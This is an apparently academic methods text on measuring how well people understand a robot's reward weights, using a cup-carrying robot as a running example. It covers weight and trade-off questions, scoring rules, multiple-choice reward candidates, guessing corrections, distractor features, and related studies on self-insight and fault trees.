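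Answers to trade-off questions reflect the range at least as well, but the questions are hard to answer. For the cup robot, one such question is "One route keeps the cup at its lowest and has a laptop closeness of 0.3. Another stays clear of the laptop. How high can the cup be on the second route before the robot likes both equally?" The answer is 0.6. Of the 373 people who answered a full set of trade-off questions in the study by Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, only 36 were perfectly consistent, and all 36 had said that every attribute mattered equally. Another 35 gave answers that implied a weight of zero for an attribute they had chosen themselves.

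Monat argues against swing questions on the grounds that people think of importance as fixed and adjust it reluctantly. His example is a buyer who puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style, and who compares three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the buyer stretches the $200 difference to fill a scale from 0 to 10, the cheapest car wins even though the other two are at least as good on everything else. It still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94, if the buyer adjusts the weights to the same extent as Fischer's participants did with swing questions. Monat prefers to have people name a terrible and an excellent price from their own experience and then rate plain importance. Of 42 people who tried both methods on three similar cars, six preferred the worst car to the middle one under swing weights and none did under Monat's method. Two thirds found plain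 importance easier to work with.

Monat chose these cases to expose the weakness of narrow ranges, so we can't infer from them how often it causes trouble. His advice to use wide ranges makes sense for robots too. The range for path length should cover every route the table allows, not just the few in the videos participants saw. But plain importance ratings would be a mistake here, because a buyer who says price matters most is reporting her own attitude, while a participant who says the robot cares about laptops may be reporting that laptops are expensive. Monat also worries that swing questions over wide ranges correct for the range twice. That can't happen with a robot, because the correct answer to a swing question is the weight per metre times the number of metres in the swing, whether the range is wide or narrow.

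Printing the range next to a plain question may not be enough to change people's answers. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen asked people to compare attributes in pairs, showed the ranges to only some of them, and found no difference between the two groups. This may be because the participants had already dealt with the ranges in other parts of the experiment.

### Scoring the answer

The measure that reward-learning researchers often use to compare two sets of weights is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

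cosine similarity = (w_H · w_R) / (|w_H| |w_R|)

where w_H holds the person's weights and w_R the robot's. Doubling all of someone's weights doesn't change it, so it fits the fact that only ratios have an answer. Suppose a participant divides her points 40, 30, 20, 10. Multiplying them by the robot's weights of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and adding up gives 245. The lengths of the two vectors are 54.8 and 4.61, so the cosine similarity is 245/(54.8 × 4.61) = 0.97.

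That score is less impressive than it sounds, because a participant who knows nothing and answers 25, 25, 25, 25 gets 0.81. Since every weight has the same sign, the angle between any two answers is at most 90 degrees and the score can't go below zero. The uninformed answer scores even higher when the robot's weights are more even. If they were 4, 3, 3 and 2, it would also score 0.97.

The measure can also give a high score despite a serious mistake. Someone who gets the size of every weight right but gives path length the wrong sign, thinking the cup robot is rewarded for long paths, scores 0.91.

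A score that is easier to interpret counts the points out of place, meaning how many of the 100 points would have to move to a different feature to make the answer correct. For 40, 30, 20, 10 it is about 13, because the laptop has 13 points too few. For the even split it is 30. Dividing the first number by the second and subtracting the result from 1 gives a relative score, which is 1 for a perfect answer, 0 for an even split and negative for anything worse:

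| Answer (laptop, height, path, person) | Cosine similarity | Points out of place | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53, 27, 13, 7 (correct) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 53, 27, 7, 13 (bottom two swapped) | 0.99 | 7 | 0.78 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0.97 | 13 | 0.56 |
| 27, 53, 13, 7 (top two swapped) | 0.81 | 27 | 0.11 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.81 | 30 | 0.00 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.87 | 47 | −0.56 |
| 7, 13, 27, 53 (order reversed) | 0.38 | 60 | −1.00 |

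Cosine similarity scores the person who puts every point on the laptop above the even split, because she has found the largest weight. The relative score puts her well below it, because she has misplaced almost half the points. Neither measure is wrong, so a researcher should decide before collecting data which kind of mistake matters more.

People who don't know the weights don't always give an even split. People who guess often give descending numbers, and someone who assigned 40, 30, 20 and 10 to the features in random order would average a cosine similarity of 0.74 and a relative score of −0.17. Others will guess from common sense that a robot with a cup should avoid a laptop. The most informative baseline is therefore the average score of people who answer the same question without seeing the robot.

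The ordinary correlation coefficient is a poor solution to the baseline problem because, although it measures each weight against the average weight, it ignores how far apart the weights are. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen point out that weights of 0.03, 0.27 and 0.70 correlate almost perfectly with weights of 0.31, 0.33 and 0.36, although the two sets describe very different preferences. For the cup robot, an answer of 28, 25, 24, 23 has a correlation of 0.997 with the truth. For the even split, the correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

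Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen compared ratios instead. In the cup robot's true weights, each feature counts twice as much as the next. In the answer 40, 30, 20, 10, the ratios between neighboring features are 1.33, 1.5 and 2, so the first two are too small and the last is right. Ratios show which part of a belief is wrong, and they don't depend on whether people used sliders or points. They don't work when someone gives a feature zero points, so the researcher needs a rule for zeros.

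Squared error is another common choice, but it makes sense only after both sets of weights are scaled to the same total. Otherwise, a participant who answered 80, 40, 20, 10 when the true weights were 4, 2, 1, 0.5 would have a large error even though the ratios are right.

### Similar weights can lead to different behaviour

All of these scores compare one set of numbers with another and ignore what the robot does with its weights. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) studies this omission for robots that estimate a user's weights. Here a person estimates the robot's weights, but the mathematics is the same. In the paper's example, a robot drives along curved paths and trades path length against jerk, which is how abruptly its acceleration changes. The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true weights, (0.5, 0.5).

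On one task the best possible reward was −5.84. The first estimate led to a route worth −5.92 and the second to one worth −6.36. When the researchers moved the goal, the second estimate led to the best route, worth −3.39, and the first to one worth −3.56. So which of the two equally good estimates did better depended on the task. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that the loss has no upper limit unless the similarity is exactly 1.

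The proof concerns the worst case, so they also simulated three robot tasks with 100 random sets of weights at a time. The correlation between cosine similarity and the reward the robot collected averaged between 0.41 and 0.45, but it varied from strongly positive to slightly negative depending on the user and the situation. Measuring the reward directly also had a problem, because a good result in one situation often didn't predict a good result in the next. In two of the three tasks, the average correlation between situations was below 0.5.

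The same problem can arise with the cup robot. Suppose it has two routes, and the second is 0.3 lower on closeness to the laptop, 0.5 higher on path length and 0.3 higher on closeness to the person. Under the robot's weights, the second route gains 1.2 and loses 0.65, so the robot takes it. A participant who answered 40, 30, 20, 10 believes the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Under those weights, the second route gains 1.2 and loses 1.3, so she would expect the robot to take the first. A participant who put all 100 points on the laptop would correctly expect the second route, although his cosine similarity is only 0.87.

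### Whether people know the weights

Researchers were comparing people's stated weights with their actual choices long before anyone studied robot rewards. The usual method is to have someone judge many cases, fit a regression to the judgements, and compare the fitted weights with the ones the person reports. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed such comparisons in 1971 and concluded that people overstate how much they use minor pieces of information and understate how much they rely on the few important ones.

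Later decision analysts disputed this. One difficulty is that fitted weights depend on how much each feature varies across the cases. Stated weights should too, but mostly don't. If every job on the list pays about the same, salary will explain very little of someone's choices, even if she cares a great deal about it and truthfully says so.

If the pattern also held for beliefs about robots, people would give answers like 40, 30, 20, 10, with too little weight on the laptop and too much on the minor features. But people who like round numbers between 10 and 100 would give the same answers, so a flat set of weights doesn't show that the participant has misunderstood the robot.

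A person may also choose without weighing features at all. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) allowed for this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In five studies, people made choices and then reported how they had made them. The researchers used computational models to identify which of a range of strategies each person had used, and compared it with the person's report. People describing a robot may likewise think that it isn't weighing features. A participant who thinks the cup robot will never go near laptops, no matter what, can't express that by dividing up 100 points. A free-text question after the weights would let them say so.

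All of this concerns people's own weights, which they might know by introspection. They have to infer another agent's weights from what it does. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) had people watch a cartoon student walk around a campus looking for food trucks, and then rate how much the student liked each truck. The ratings closely followed a model that infers which preferences would make the path sensible. This suggests that people can turn a path into graded judgements about what someone wants. But the cartoon student had no true preferences to recover, and liking one truck more than another is simpler than trading off four features along a route. People who watched the Highway and Pacman agents often failed to work out even the order of the agents' priorities.

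### Tuning the weights of a lunar lander

Setting weights to get a particular behaviour is a third kind of task, and experts find it hard. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 11 people with a master's degree or doctorate who use reinforcement learning in their work. The study used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a vehicle must land between two flags. Its reward is a weighted sum of eight features, including progress towards the pad, tilt, engine use, crashing and landing safely.

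Participants tried to match an expert's preferences rather than guess an existing robot's weights. The domain expert, one of the researchers, had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. Participants saw 15 of these pairs, then adjusted the weights to bring the reward closer to the expert's choices, stopping when they were satisfied. Everyone could see the total reward their weights gave each clip. Six of the 11 also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is based on Kendall's tau. It is 1 if the expert's chosen clip gets the higher reward in every pair, and −1 if it always gets the lower one.

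The researchers then trained landers on each participant's final reward and counted how often they touched down on the pad. The average success rate was 63% for people who had seen the coefficient and 20% for the others (one-sided p = 0.042). The first group also reported about 30% less mental workload. Only six people saw the coefficient and five did not, so one person more or less could change the result. Among those five, one participant's landers succeeded 99% of the time and the other four participants scored zero. The work was slow even with the coefficient, taking an average of 44 adjustments per person against 50 without it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found that the coefficient helped 11 practitioners choose between finished reward functions, which is closer to a multiple-choice question.

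Some participants failed because their final weights had the wrong sign. The feature for progress towards the pad is the change in distance, so it needs a negative weight for the lander to approach. Two of the 11 participants gave it a positive weight, and their landers never touched down on the pad. Another participant, whose landers also never touched down there, had put a positive weight on crashing. Specialists made these mistakes after dozens of adjustments, with a written description of each feature in front of them, so it is worth asking ordinary users the separate question about direction too.

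The weights were a poor guide to success. Four participants produced landers that succeeded at least 99% of the time, but the ratio between their weights for landing safely and for crashing ranged from 1 to 200. One of these four had nearly the same weights as a participant outside the group (cosine similarity 0.998). Both gave −1 to distance, 1 to leg contact, −10 to crashing and 10 to a safe landing, and each of their other weights differed by less than 1. The first participant's landers succeeded every time and the second's never did, although the second agreed slightly better with the expert's choices (0.68 against 0.62).

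The difference in units probably explains part of this. A lander can crash or land safely only once, but it can use its engines at every step, and the participant whose landers failed had penalized each use of either engine by 0.1. Such small penalties can add up over a long descent, but they hardly affect the cosine similarity, which depends mostly on the two weights of 10. Multiplying each weight by its feature's typical total over a landing would make the eight numbers comparable.

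## Asking people to pick the robot's reward from several candidates

A multiple-choice question shows participants several complete rewards and asks which one is the robot's, so nobody has to produce a number. This helps people who know more than their numbers show. For example, the participant who rounds the cup robot's shares to tens, and so gives path length and closeness to the person the same weight, may well recognise the right bar chart. The drawback is that participants can only express beliefs the researcher thought of in advance.

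### Ways to show the candidates

A researcher can present a candidate in at least four ways:

| Format | The cup robot's reward as an option |
|---|---|
| Formula | Score = −4 × laptop − 2 × height − 1 × path − 0.5 × person |
| Bar chart | Bars of 53, 27, 13 and 7 |
| Sentence | "It avoids the laptop above all, then keeps the cup low." |
| Named character | "The Laptop Guard" |

Formulas are exact, but many people can't read them. Bar charts show the proportions at a glance. Sentences are easy to read but tend to lose the proportions. The sentence in the table also fits a robot with weights of 1.5, 1.2, 1 and 0.5, which gives the laptop only slightly more weight than cup height. Names lose even more information. Among the Highway agents that Septon and colleagues trained, "Good Citizen" is a fair hint at a car that keeps to the rightmost lane, but few people would guess from "Dazed and Confused"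 that the rightmost lane is that car's second priority.

One advantage of sentences over weight questions is that they can describe rules that no division of 100 points can express. For example, if some participants may think the cup robot will never go near a laptop, however long the detour, the researcher can include that belief as an option.

### Building the options

The cup robot's real weights are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, in the order laptop, height, path, person. All four are penalties, so the lists here omit the minus signs. A researcher can create wrong options by changing these weights to match mistakes that people might make.

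Multiplying all the weights by the same factor doesn't produce a wrong option. The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 describe the same reward as the robot's actual weights, so a question that offered both sets would have two right answers, and about half of the people who understood the robot perfectly would be marked wrong. Two options that differ only in a weight that never affects behaviour, such as the bonus for bringing the cup closer to its destination, cause the same problem.

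Two useful wrong options are (3, 4, 1, 0.5), which puts cup height above the laptop, and (1.5, 1.2, 1, 0.5), which keeps the right order but makes the weights too even. The researcher should then convert every option to the same total. Otherwise the tallest bar of the even option would be less than half the height of the tallest bar in the other two, although the overall size of the weights means nothing:

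| Option | Weights | Points out of 100 | Points out of place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's reward | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 53, 27, 13, 7 | 0 |
| Height first | 3, 4, 1, 0.5 | 35, 47, 12, 6 | 20 |
| Too even | 1.5, 1.2, 1, 0.5 | 36, 29, 24, 12 | 18 |

The two wrong options are about equally far from the truth, but they attract different people. If participants choose the option closest to what they believe, the even option will attract those who think all four features count equally. The height-first option will attract people who think height matters most, but also people who think height and the laptop matter equally, because their belief (40, 40, 13 and 7) is 7 points from that option and 13 from the truth. With a full swap, (2, 4, 1, 0.5), these people would be equally far from the height-first option and the truth, so picking that option would be better evidence that someone has the order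 wrong.

A correct pick can also hide a mistake. Someone who believes that the robot cares only about the laptop is 47 points from the correct option, 65 from the height-first option and 64 from the even one, so he will pick correctly. On the weight question, his answer of 100, 0, 0, 0 scored worse than an even split. A "none of these is close" option would let him report that no option matches his belief, and a free-text question afterwards ("What would you change about the option you picked?") would let people whose beliefs are closer to an option describe the difference.

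The wrong options largely determine how hard the question is. Suppose participants rule out whatever contradicts what they know and then guess among the rest:

| Wrong options | Knows nothing | Knows only that the laptop comes first | Knows the whole order |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 4, 0.5) and (0.5, 2, 1, 4) | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| (3, 4, 1, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.2, 1, 0.5) | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| (4, 1, 2, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.2, 1, 0.5) | 33% | 33% | 50% |

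With the easiest set of candidates, a participant who has noticed one thing about the robot scores like an expert. With the middle set, she scores as well as someone who knows the whole order. Only the last set separates her from that person, and even then by just 17 percentage points, so detecting the difference would take a large group.

Participants can also get clues from the options themselves. The laptop comes first in two of the three original options, so someone who has never seen the robot might conclude that it probably does come first. Pairing each order with both steep and even weights removes this clue. The options would be (4, 2, 1, 0.5), (2, 4, 1, 0.5), (1.5, 1.2, 1, 0.5) and (1.2, 1.5, 1, 0.5). Each pick then shows separately whether the participant has the order right and whether they have the proportions right, and a guesser has a one in two chance on each.

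If the participants taught the robot themselves, another useful wrong option is the reward they meant to teach. The cup robot's teacher wanted it to keep well clear of the person, so her intended weights might be (4, 2, 1, 3). If she picks those weights, she is assuming that the robot learned what she meant to teach.

Finally, participants need to have seen behaviour that distinguishes the candidate rewards. All three rewards in the original set favour the detour over the straight route, so a participant who had watched only that choice would have to guess.

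### Correcting for guessing

If 60% of participants pick the right reward out of three, the group has done better than the 33% expected from guessing, but not by as much as 60% suggests. The usual correction rescales the result so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect group gives 1:

corrected score = (share correct − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where k is the number of options. Here that is (0.60 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.40. If every participant either knew the answer or guessed at random, 40% would know it, and a third of the other 60% would get it by luck.

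People rarely divide neatly into those who know the answer and those who guess at random. If everyone can rule out the height-first option, and those who don't know the answer guess between the other two, then 60% correct means that only 20% know, since half of the remaining 80% guess right. If instead nobody guesses and 40% are convinced that the weights are nearly even, then 60% know, and the correction gives too low a figure. The wrong picks help show whether people were guessing at random. If they were, the two wrong options would get about 20% each, so a split of 38% and 2% would suggest a shared misconception or partial knowledge.

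The correction also doesn't make a small study more precise. If 18 out of 30 participants are right, the 95% interval around the corrected score runs from about 0.14 to 0.66. A single question shows very little about one person, because someone guessing among three options is right a third of the time. Someone guessing on three such questions, each about a different robot, would get all of them right only one time in 27.

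Towers and colleagues gave people four options for the goal of a Pacman agent that tried to die quickly. People chose correctly 45% of the time, which is a score of 0.27 after correcting for guessing. Survival drew 21% of the answers, only slightly more than the average of 18% for the three wrong options, so this is weak evidence that people confuse the direction of a reward.

### Asking for a probability on each candidate

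A single pick doesn't show whether a participant was confident or made a lucky guess. Researchers can find out by asking how likely each option is, for example by having participants distribute ten tokens among the options. This requires some of the arithmetic that multiple choice was supposed to avoid, but tokens are easier to handle than weights.

The scoring rule has to give participants their highest expected score when they report what they actually believe. Awarding the probability that a participant put on the right answer does not do this. Suppose she believes there is a 60% chance that the first option is the robot's reward, 10% for the height-first option and 30% for the even one. She can expect 0.6² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.46 points if she reports those beliefs, but 0.60 if she claims to be certain of the first option.

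A proper scoring rule is one that gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe. A common example is the quadratic rule, or Brier score:

penalty = (p₁ − x₁)² + (p₂ − x₂)² + (p₃ − x₃)²

where the p's are the reported probabilities and x is 1 for the robot's reward and 0 for the others. A participant's expected penalty equals the squared distance between her report and her belief, plus an amount that her report doesn't affect, so she does best by making the distance zero. In the example, honesty has an expected penalty of 0.54 and false certainty 0.80.

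Someone who puts a third on each of three options has a penalty of 2/3. Dividing by that number and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score with a natural zero:

| Probabilities (robot's reward, height first, too even) | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.86 | −0.29 |
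| 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | −2.00 |

The participant who has ruled out one option now scores higher than the one who knows nothing. With a single pick, that difference shows up only on average over many people. Another proper rule uses the logarithm of the probability on the right answer, but it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who put zero there. People with ten tokens will often put zero on some option, so the quadratic rule is more practical. Neither rule helps when a person's belief matches none of the options. The person who thinks the robot cares only about the laptop will still put most of his tokens on the right answer.

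### Whether people recognise weights they can't state

The best evidence that picking is easier than stating comes from studies of people's own judgements. The weights people state often don't match the weights that a regression fits to their decisions. Reilly and Doherty, in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992) and an earlier study from 1989, instead asked people to pick out their own weights from a set that included other participants' weights. People succeeded far more often than chance.

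Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reviewed this work and noted that the usual comparison of stated and fitted weights, applied to the same people, still gave poor to moderate results. They think stated weights may understate what people know, partly because people state them only once, after many judgements, whereas fitted weights draw on every judgement. They also consider recognition the more sensitive test because it gives people cues that free recall doesn't.

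*Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) describes the 1992 study in more detail, which makes the contrast between stating and picking less clear. The study had four conditions, with six or twelve attributes that were either unrelated or correlated as in real life. With twelve correlated attributes, the average correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.92, so these people stated their weights very well. With twelve unrelated attributes it was only 0.69, yet people were best at recognising their own weights in that condition. This is probably because the participants' judgements differed more there (the average correlation between two people's judgements was 0.41, against 0.58 in the correlated condition), which made their own weights easier to tell from the others.

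Harries ran a similar test with 32 British family doctors. They had previously decided how likely they would be to prescribe certain drugs to hypothetical patients, and had rated how much each piece of information influenced them. On average ten months later, each doctor saw twelve bar charts of weights, one of them their own and the rest drawn at random from their colleagues', and chose the three most likely to be theirs. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The doctors did this once for fitted weights and once for stated ones:

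| Decision | Found their fitted weights | Found their stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs to lower blood lipids | 17 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Preventive drugs for migraine | 12 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Hormone replacement therapy | 1 of 8 | 4 of 9 |

The lipid results are clearly better than guessing, with 17 out of 30 successes, or 0.42 after correcting for chance. The migraine results have a corrected score of 0.20, and the evidence that they beat guessing is weaker than Harries's p = 0.029 suggests. That is the probability that guessing would produce exactly 12 successes, and the probability of 12 or more is 0.051. The hormone results include too few doctors to show anything.

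Reilly and Doherty's participants sometimes said they remembered a particular number they had assigned. Newell and Shanks think this is less likely for the doctors, who saw charts instead of numbers and had waited ten months. To pick the right chart, though, a participant needs to know how it differs from the others, which isn't the same as knowing her own weights. The doctors agreed with each other more about migraine than about lipids, and they recognised their migraine weights less often than their lipid weights, even though they had stated the migraine weights slightly better.

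Harries also found that the doctors who recognised their stated weights tended to have weights closer to those in their colleagues' charts. One of her explanations is that doctors tend to pick the weights that the profession agrees on, so a doctor with conventional weights picks her own. Participants in a robot study could likewise pick the most sensible reward, and if that is the robot's reward, they will be right without having learned anything from watching it.

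The result may also not carry over because the doctors had each made over a hundred decisions and were looking for their own weights. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), the published report of the study, suggests that what doctors know is how much they attend to each piece of information. If so, people watching a robot lack the main thing that helped the doctors, because they can't observe what the robot attends to. They have also usually seen only a handful of routes, so they may not know enough about the reward for any question format to help.

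*Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes research on people's own weights as comparing two estimates, one from statistics and one from what the person reports. A mismatch can come from an error in either. Studying a robot's weights is easier in one respect, because they are known exactly and only the estimate from the participant is uncertain.

### Using candidate rewards to correct a robot

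The same format can be used to find out what a person wants instead of what she knows. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) introduces REVEALE, a method for robots that may have learned the wrong reward. In its example, a self-driving car's training data show a driver stopping for a pedestrian with two dogs, but never show dogs on their own. Four rewards fit these data equally well. The car could ignore dogs, stop for pedestrians with dogs, stop for pedestrians or dogs, or stop for every object, including leaves and plastic bags. The driver meant the third, but if the car learned the second, it might not stop for a stray dog.

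In REVEALE, the robot starts with the reward that best fits its data. A human tester picks a situation, and the robot shows its reward there and how much each feature contributes. If the tester rejects this explanation, the robot shows one based on another reward that is plausible given the data, and the tester chooses the better of the two. The robot then drops the rewards that conflict with the choice and repeats the process until its explanations pass in every test situation. For a linear reward, one of the explanations Mahmud and colleagues tested consists of the weights themselves, so the tester in effect chooses between two sets of weights.

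They calculate that each choice halves the range of possible rewards on average, so seven choices would leave less than 1% of it. This assumes that the pairs of explanations are random and that the tester never makes a mistake. In their simulations with linear rewards, accuracy levelled off at 64 choices. The paper reports no experiment with human testers, so it's unclear how well people would choose.

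Mahmud and colleagues also tried explanations that show the size of each weight without its sign. In the simulated dog-walking task, the car's average reward was −2.01 when the explanations included the signs, close to the best possible −2.00. Without the signs it was −15.6, much worse than the −4.19 of a car that got no feedback on explanations. From the choices, the car had learned that dogs mattered but not whether it should stop for them. A bar chart with four upward bars for the cup robot has the same flaw, unless the labels give the direction, as in "staying away from the laptop".

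REVEALE also shows why the question needs careful wording. Its testers choose the reward they want the robot to have, and the robot treats their choice as correct. In a test of understanding, the correct answer is the reward the robot already has, even if it is a bad one. A teacher who sees both kinds of question on similar screens may answer "Which of these describes the robot?" as if it were "Which of these should describe the robot?" The researcher can ask both, one after the other. If the cup robot's teacher gives (4, 2, 1, 3) as the reward she wants and (4, 2, 1, 0.5) as the reward the robot has, she thinks the robot still has to learn the fourth weight.

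## Deciding which features to put on the list

The researcher has to decide which features to name before anyone can rank them, weigh them or choose between candidate rewards. A participant who reads "staying away from the laptop, keeping the cup low, keeping the path short, staying away from the person" learns of four things the cup robot's reward might include, even ones she missed while watching it. With a blank page, she would have to think of the laptop herself. A participant given the list will also assume that speed doesn't matter, because it isn't there. She can also answer by guessing, since anyone can put four phrases in some order.

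Whether it is a problem to tell participants the features depends on the purpose of the study. Merker and colleagues were testing whether naming one feature would direct people's attention to it, so participants needed to know the features already. The researchers told them all four objectives of the cup task at the start and reminded them before each condition. In a study of what people learn by watching a robot, the same briefing would give them part of the answer.

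### What a list can add or leave out

A list can differ from the robot's features, or from the features a participant has in mind:

| List | Features shown | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the robot's features | Laptop, height, path, person | Nobody can pick a wrong feature |
| With a distractor feature | Laptop, height, path, person, speed | Participants can wrongly pick speed |
| Without a feature the robot uses | Height, path, person | Nobody can give the right answer |
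| Without a feature the participant believes in | Laptop, height, path, person, shown to someone who thinks speed matters | Her mistake stays hidden |

The exact list suits participants who already know the features and may be wrong only about their order or weights, such as the engineers who built the robot. Sanneman and Shah point out that an earlier experiment, in which people watched a robot and then picked out its best route, assumed that the participants knew the right features. People who have seen only a few routes may well not know them.

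Suppose a participant thinks speed accounts for half of the robot's reward. If she could, she would give 50 points to speed, 27 to the laptop, 13 to height, 7 to path length and 3 to the person. On a list without speed, she doubles the other numbers to 54, 26, 14 and 6 so that they add up to 100. Each is within a point of the true weight, so she gets a nearly perfect score although she is wrong about half of the reward.

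Leaving out a feature that the robot uses distorts the answers of people who understand the reward. If the laptop isn't on the list, someone who knows all the weights will give 57 points to cup height, 29 to path and 14 to person. Those numbers have the right ratios, but a researcher who didn't know about the laptop would conclude that cup height makes up more than half of the reward. A feature can be left out when the researcher shortens a long list, or when the robot has learned a feature that nobody has named.

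### Scoring a list with distractor features

Distractor features are the only way for a list to show whether people know what the robot ignores. Sanneman and Shah's feature sub-selection assessment uses them. Its formula is that of the feature ranking score, with the chosen features counted alongside the orderings:

feature sub-selection score = |(F_H ∪ W_H) ∩ (F_R ∪ W_R)| / |(F_H ∪ W_H) ∪ (F_R ∪ W_R)|

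F_H is the set of features the person ticks, and W_H is the set of pairwise orderings implied by the weights she gives them. F_R and W_R are the corresponding sets for the robot.

The cup robot has four features and six orderings, which makes ten items. Suppose a participant picks laptop, height and speed, in that order. Her list has three features and three orderings (laptop above height, laptop above speed, height above speed), which makes six items. Three of them are also on the robot's list: laptop, height, and laptop above height. The two lists contain 10 + 6 − 3 = 13 different items, so her score is 3/13 = 0.23.

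Here are some other answers to a list of eight, made up of the robot's four features and four distractors:

| Answer, most important first | Items shared | Items in either set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, height, path, person | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Laptop, height, path, person, speed | 10 | 15 | 0.67 |
| Speed, laptop, height, path, person | 10 | 15 | 0.67 |
| Laptop, height, path | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |
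| Height, path, person | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Laptop, height | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |
| All eight, with the robot's four first and in order | 10 | 36 | 0.28 |
| Laptop, height, speed | 3 | 13 | 0.23 |

The score doesn't depend on where a participant ranks a distractor. Someone who thinks speed matters most gets the same 0.67 as someone who thinks it matters least, because the robot has no orderings involving speed for theirs to match. Missing the laptop also lowers the score exactly as much as missing the person, although the laptop has eight times the weight.

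One solution is to give every unticked feature a weight of zero and compute the feature ranking score over the whole list. With only speed as a distractor, the robot's ranking then has ten pairwise orderings, including the four that put a real feature above speed. The participant who puts speed last matches all ten and scores 1.00, while the one who puts it first scores 6/14 = 0.43. But a participant who wrongly ticked speed and put it last loses no points for ticking it, so it's also useful to report how many of the robot's features each participant found and how many distractors they ticked.

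Random guessing scores lower when the list includes distractors. People who randomly tick and order four of the eight features average 0.16, compared with 0.56 when the list contains only the robot's four features. Ticking all eight and ordering them at random averages 0.18. The participant who answered laptop, height, speed scored 0.23, barely above chance, even though she put the two heaviest features in the right order. People who know the most important features but leave out the others can therefore score low.

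### Choosing the distractors

A distractor is useful only if people might believe it is part of the robot's reward. In simulations of the cup task, Merker and colleagues added four irrelevant features, one each for an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker on the table. They asked a language model, GPT-5.2, which of the eight features a typical person would consider necessary to do the task safely and successfully, and kept only those. They filtered the list so that the robot would ask about things that matter, and because a long list burdens the person answering and makes her feedback worse.

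In a test of understanding, the same filter is good for finding weak distractors. If a language model can rule out the fork from a description of the task, a participant can probably do so without watching the robot and get credit for common sense. Speed is a better distractor because many people would expect it to be part of a robot's reward. How upright the cup stays would also be a better distractor. It was one of the four real features in Merker and colleagues' task but has no weight in the cup robot's reward.

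A feature that isn't in the reward only works as a distractor if people can tell it apart from the real features by watching the robot. If the cup robot always moves at the same speed, the shortest path is also the quickest, so someone who ticks "getting there quickly" has described its behaviour correctly. The researcher can check for this by comparing the values of the distractor and the real features over many routes. If the distractor rises and falls with a real feature, the researcher has to remove it or show participants routes where the two differ.

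Each distractor also adds work for participants, which is another reason to have them pick the features that matter before they rank or weigh anything.

### People barely notice what is missing

The best evidence on incomplete lists comes from a study of people's judgments about why a car won't start. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tests whether the form of a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, changes how likely people think each cause is.

 

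*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports a study in which students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures come from each of several causes. One group saw six named causes and a category called "All Other Problems". Two other groups saw only three of the six causes, plus "All Other Problems". The instructions said that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

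| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed (29 people) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
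| "All other" if it had absorbed the removed causes | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The group whose tree left out the starting system, ignition and mischief should have moved the 39 points for those causes to "all other". They moved about 6, or 16%, and gave the rest to the causes still on the page. The group whose tree left out battery, fuel and engine moved 28% of the points for those causes. A second study by the same researchers replicated the result, and people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures to be less likely overall.

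Expertise helps somewhat. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience who saw the shortened tree gave 21.5 points to "all other", when 44.1 would have been right. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people, but the mechanics moved 41% of the missing points to "all other", against 16% for students with the same tree. The two groups of mechanics were small, with only 13 and 16 people. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also more accurate and less biased, but still didn't adjust completely.

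Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for the effect: availability, ambiguity and credibility. If the cup robot's list omits the laptop, availability means that participants don't think of the laptop because nothing reminds them of it. Ambiguity means that they stretch a listed feature to cover it, for example by counting the laptop as part of "staying away from the person". Credibility means that they trust the researcher to have listed everything important. The students' instructions warned them that the list was probably incomplete, so a warning alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

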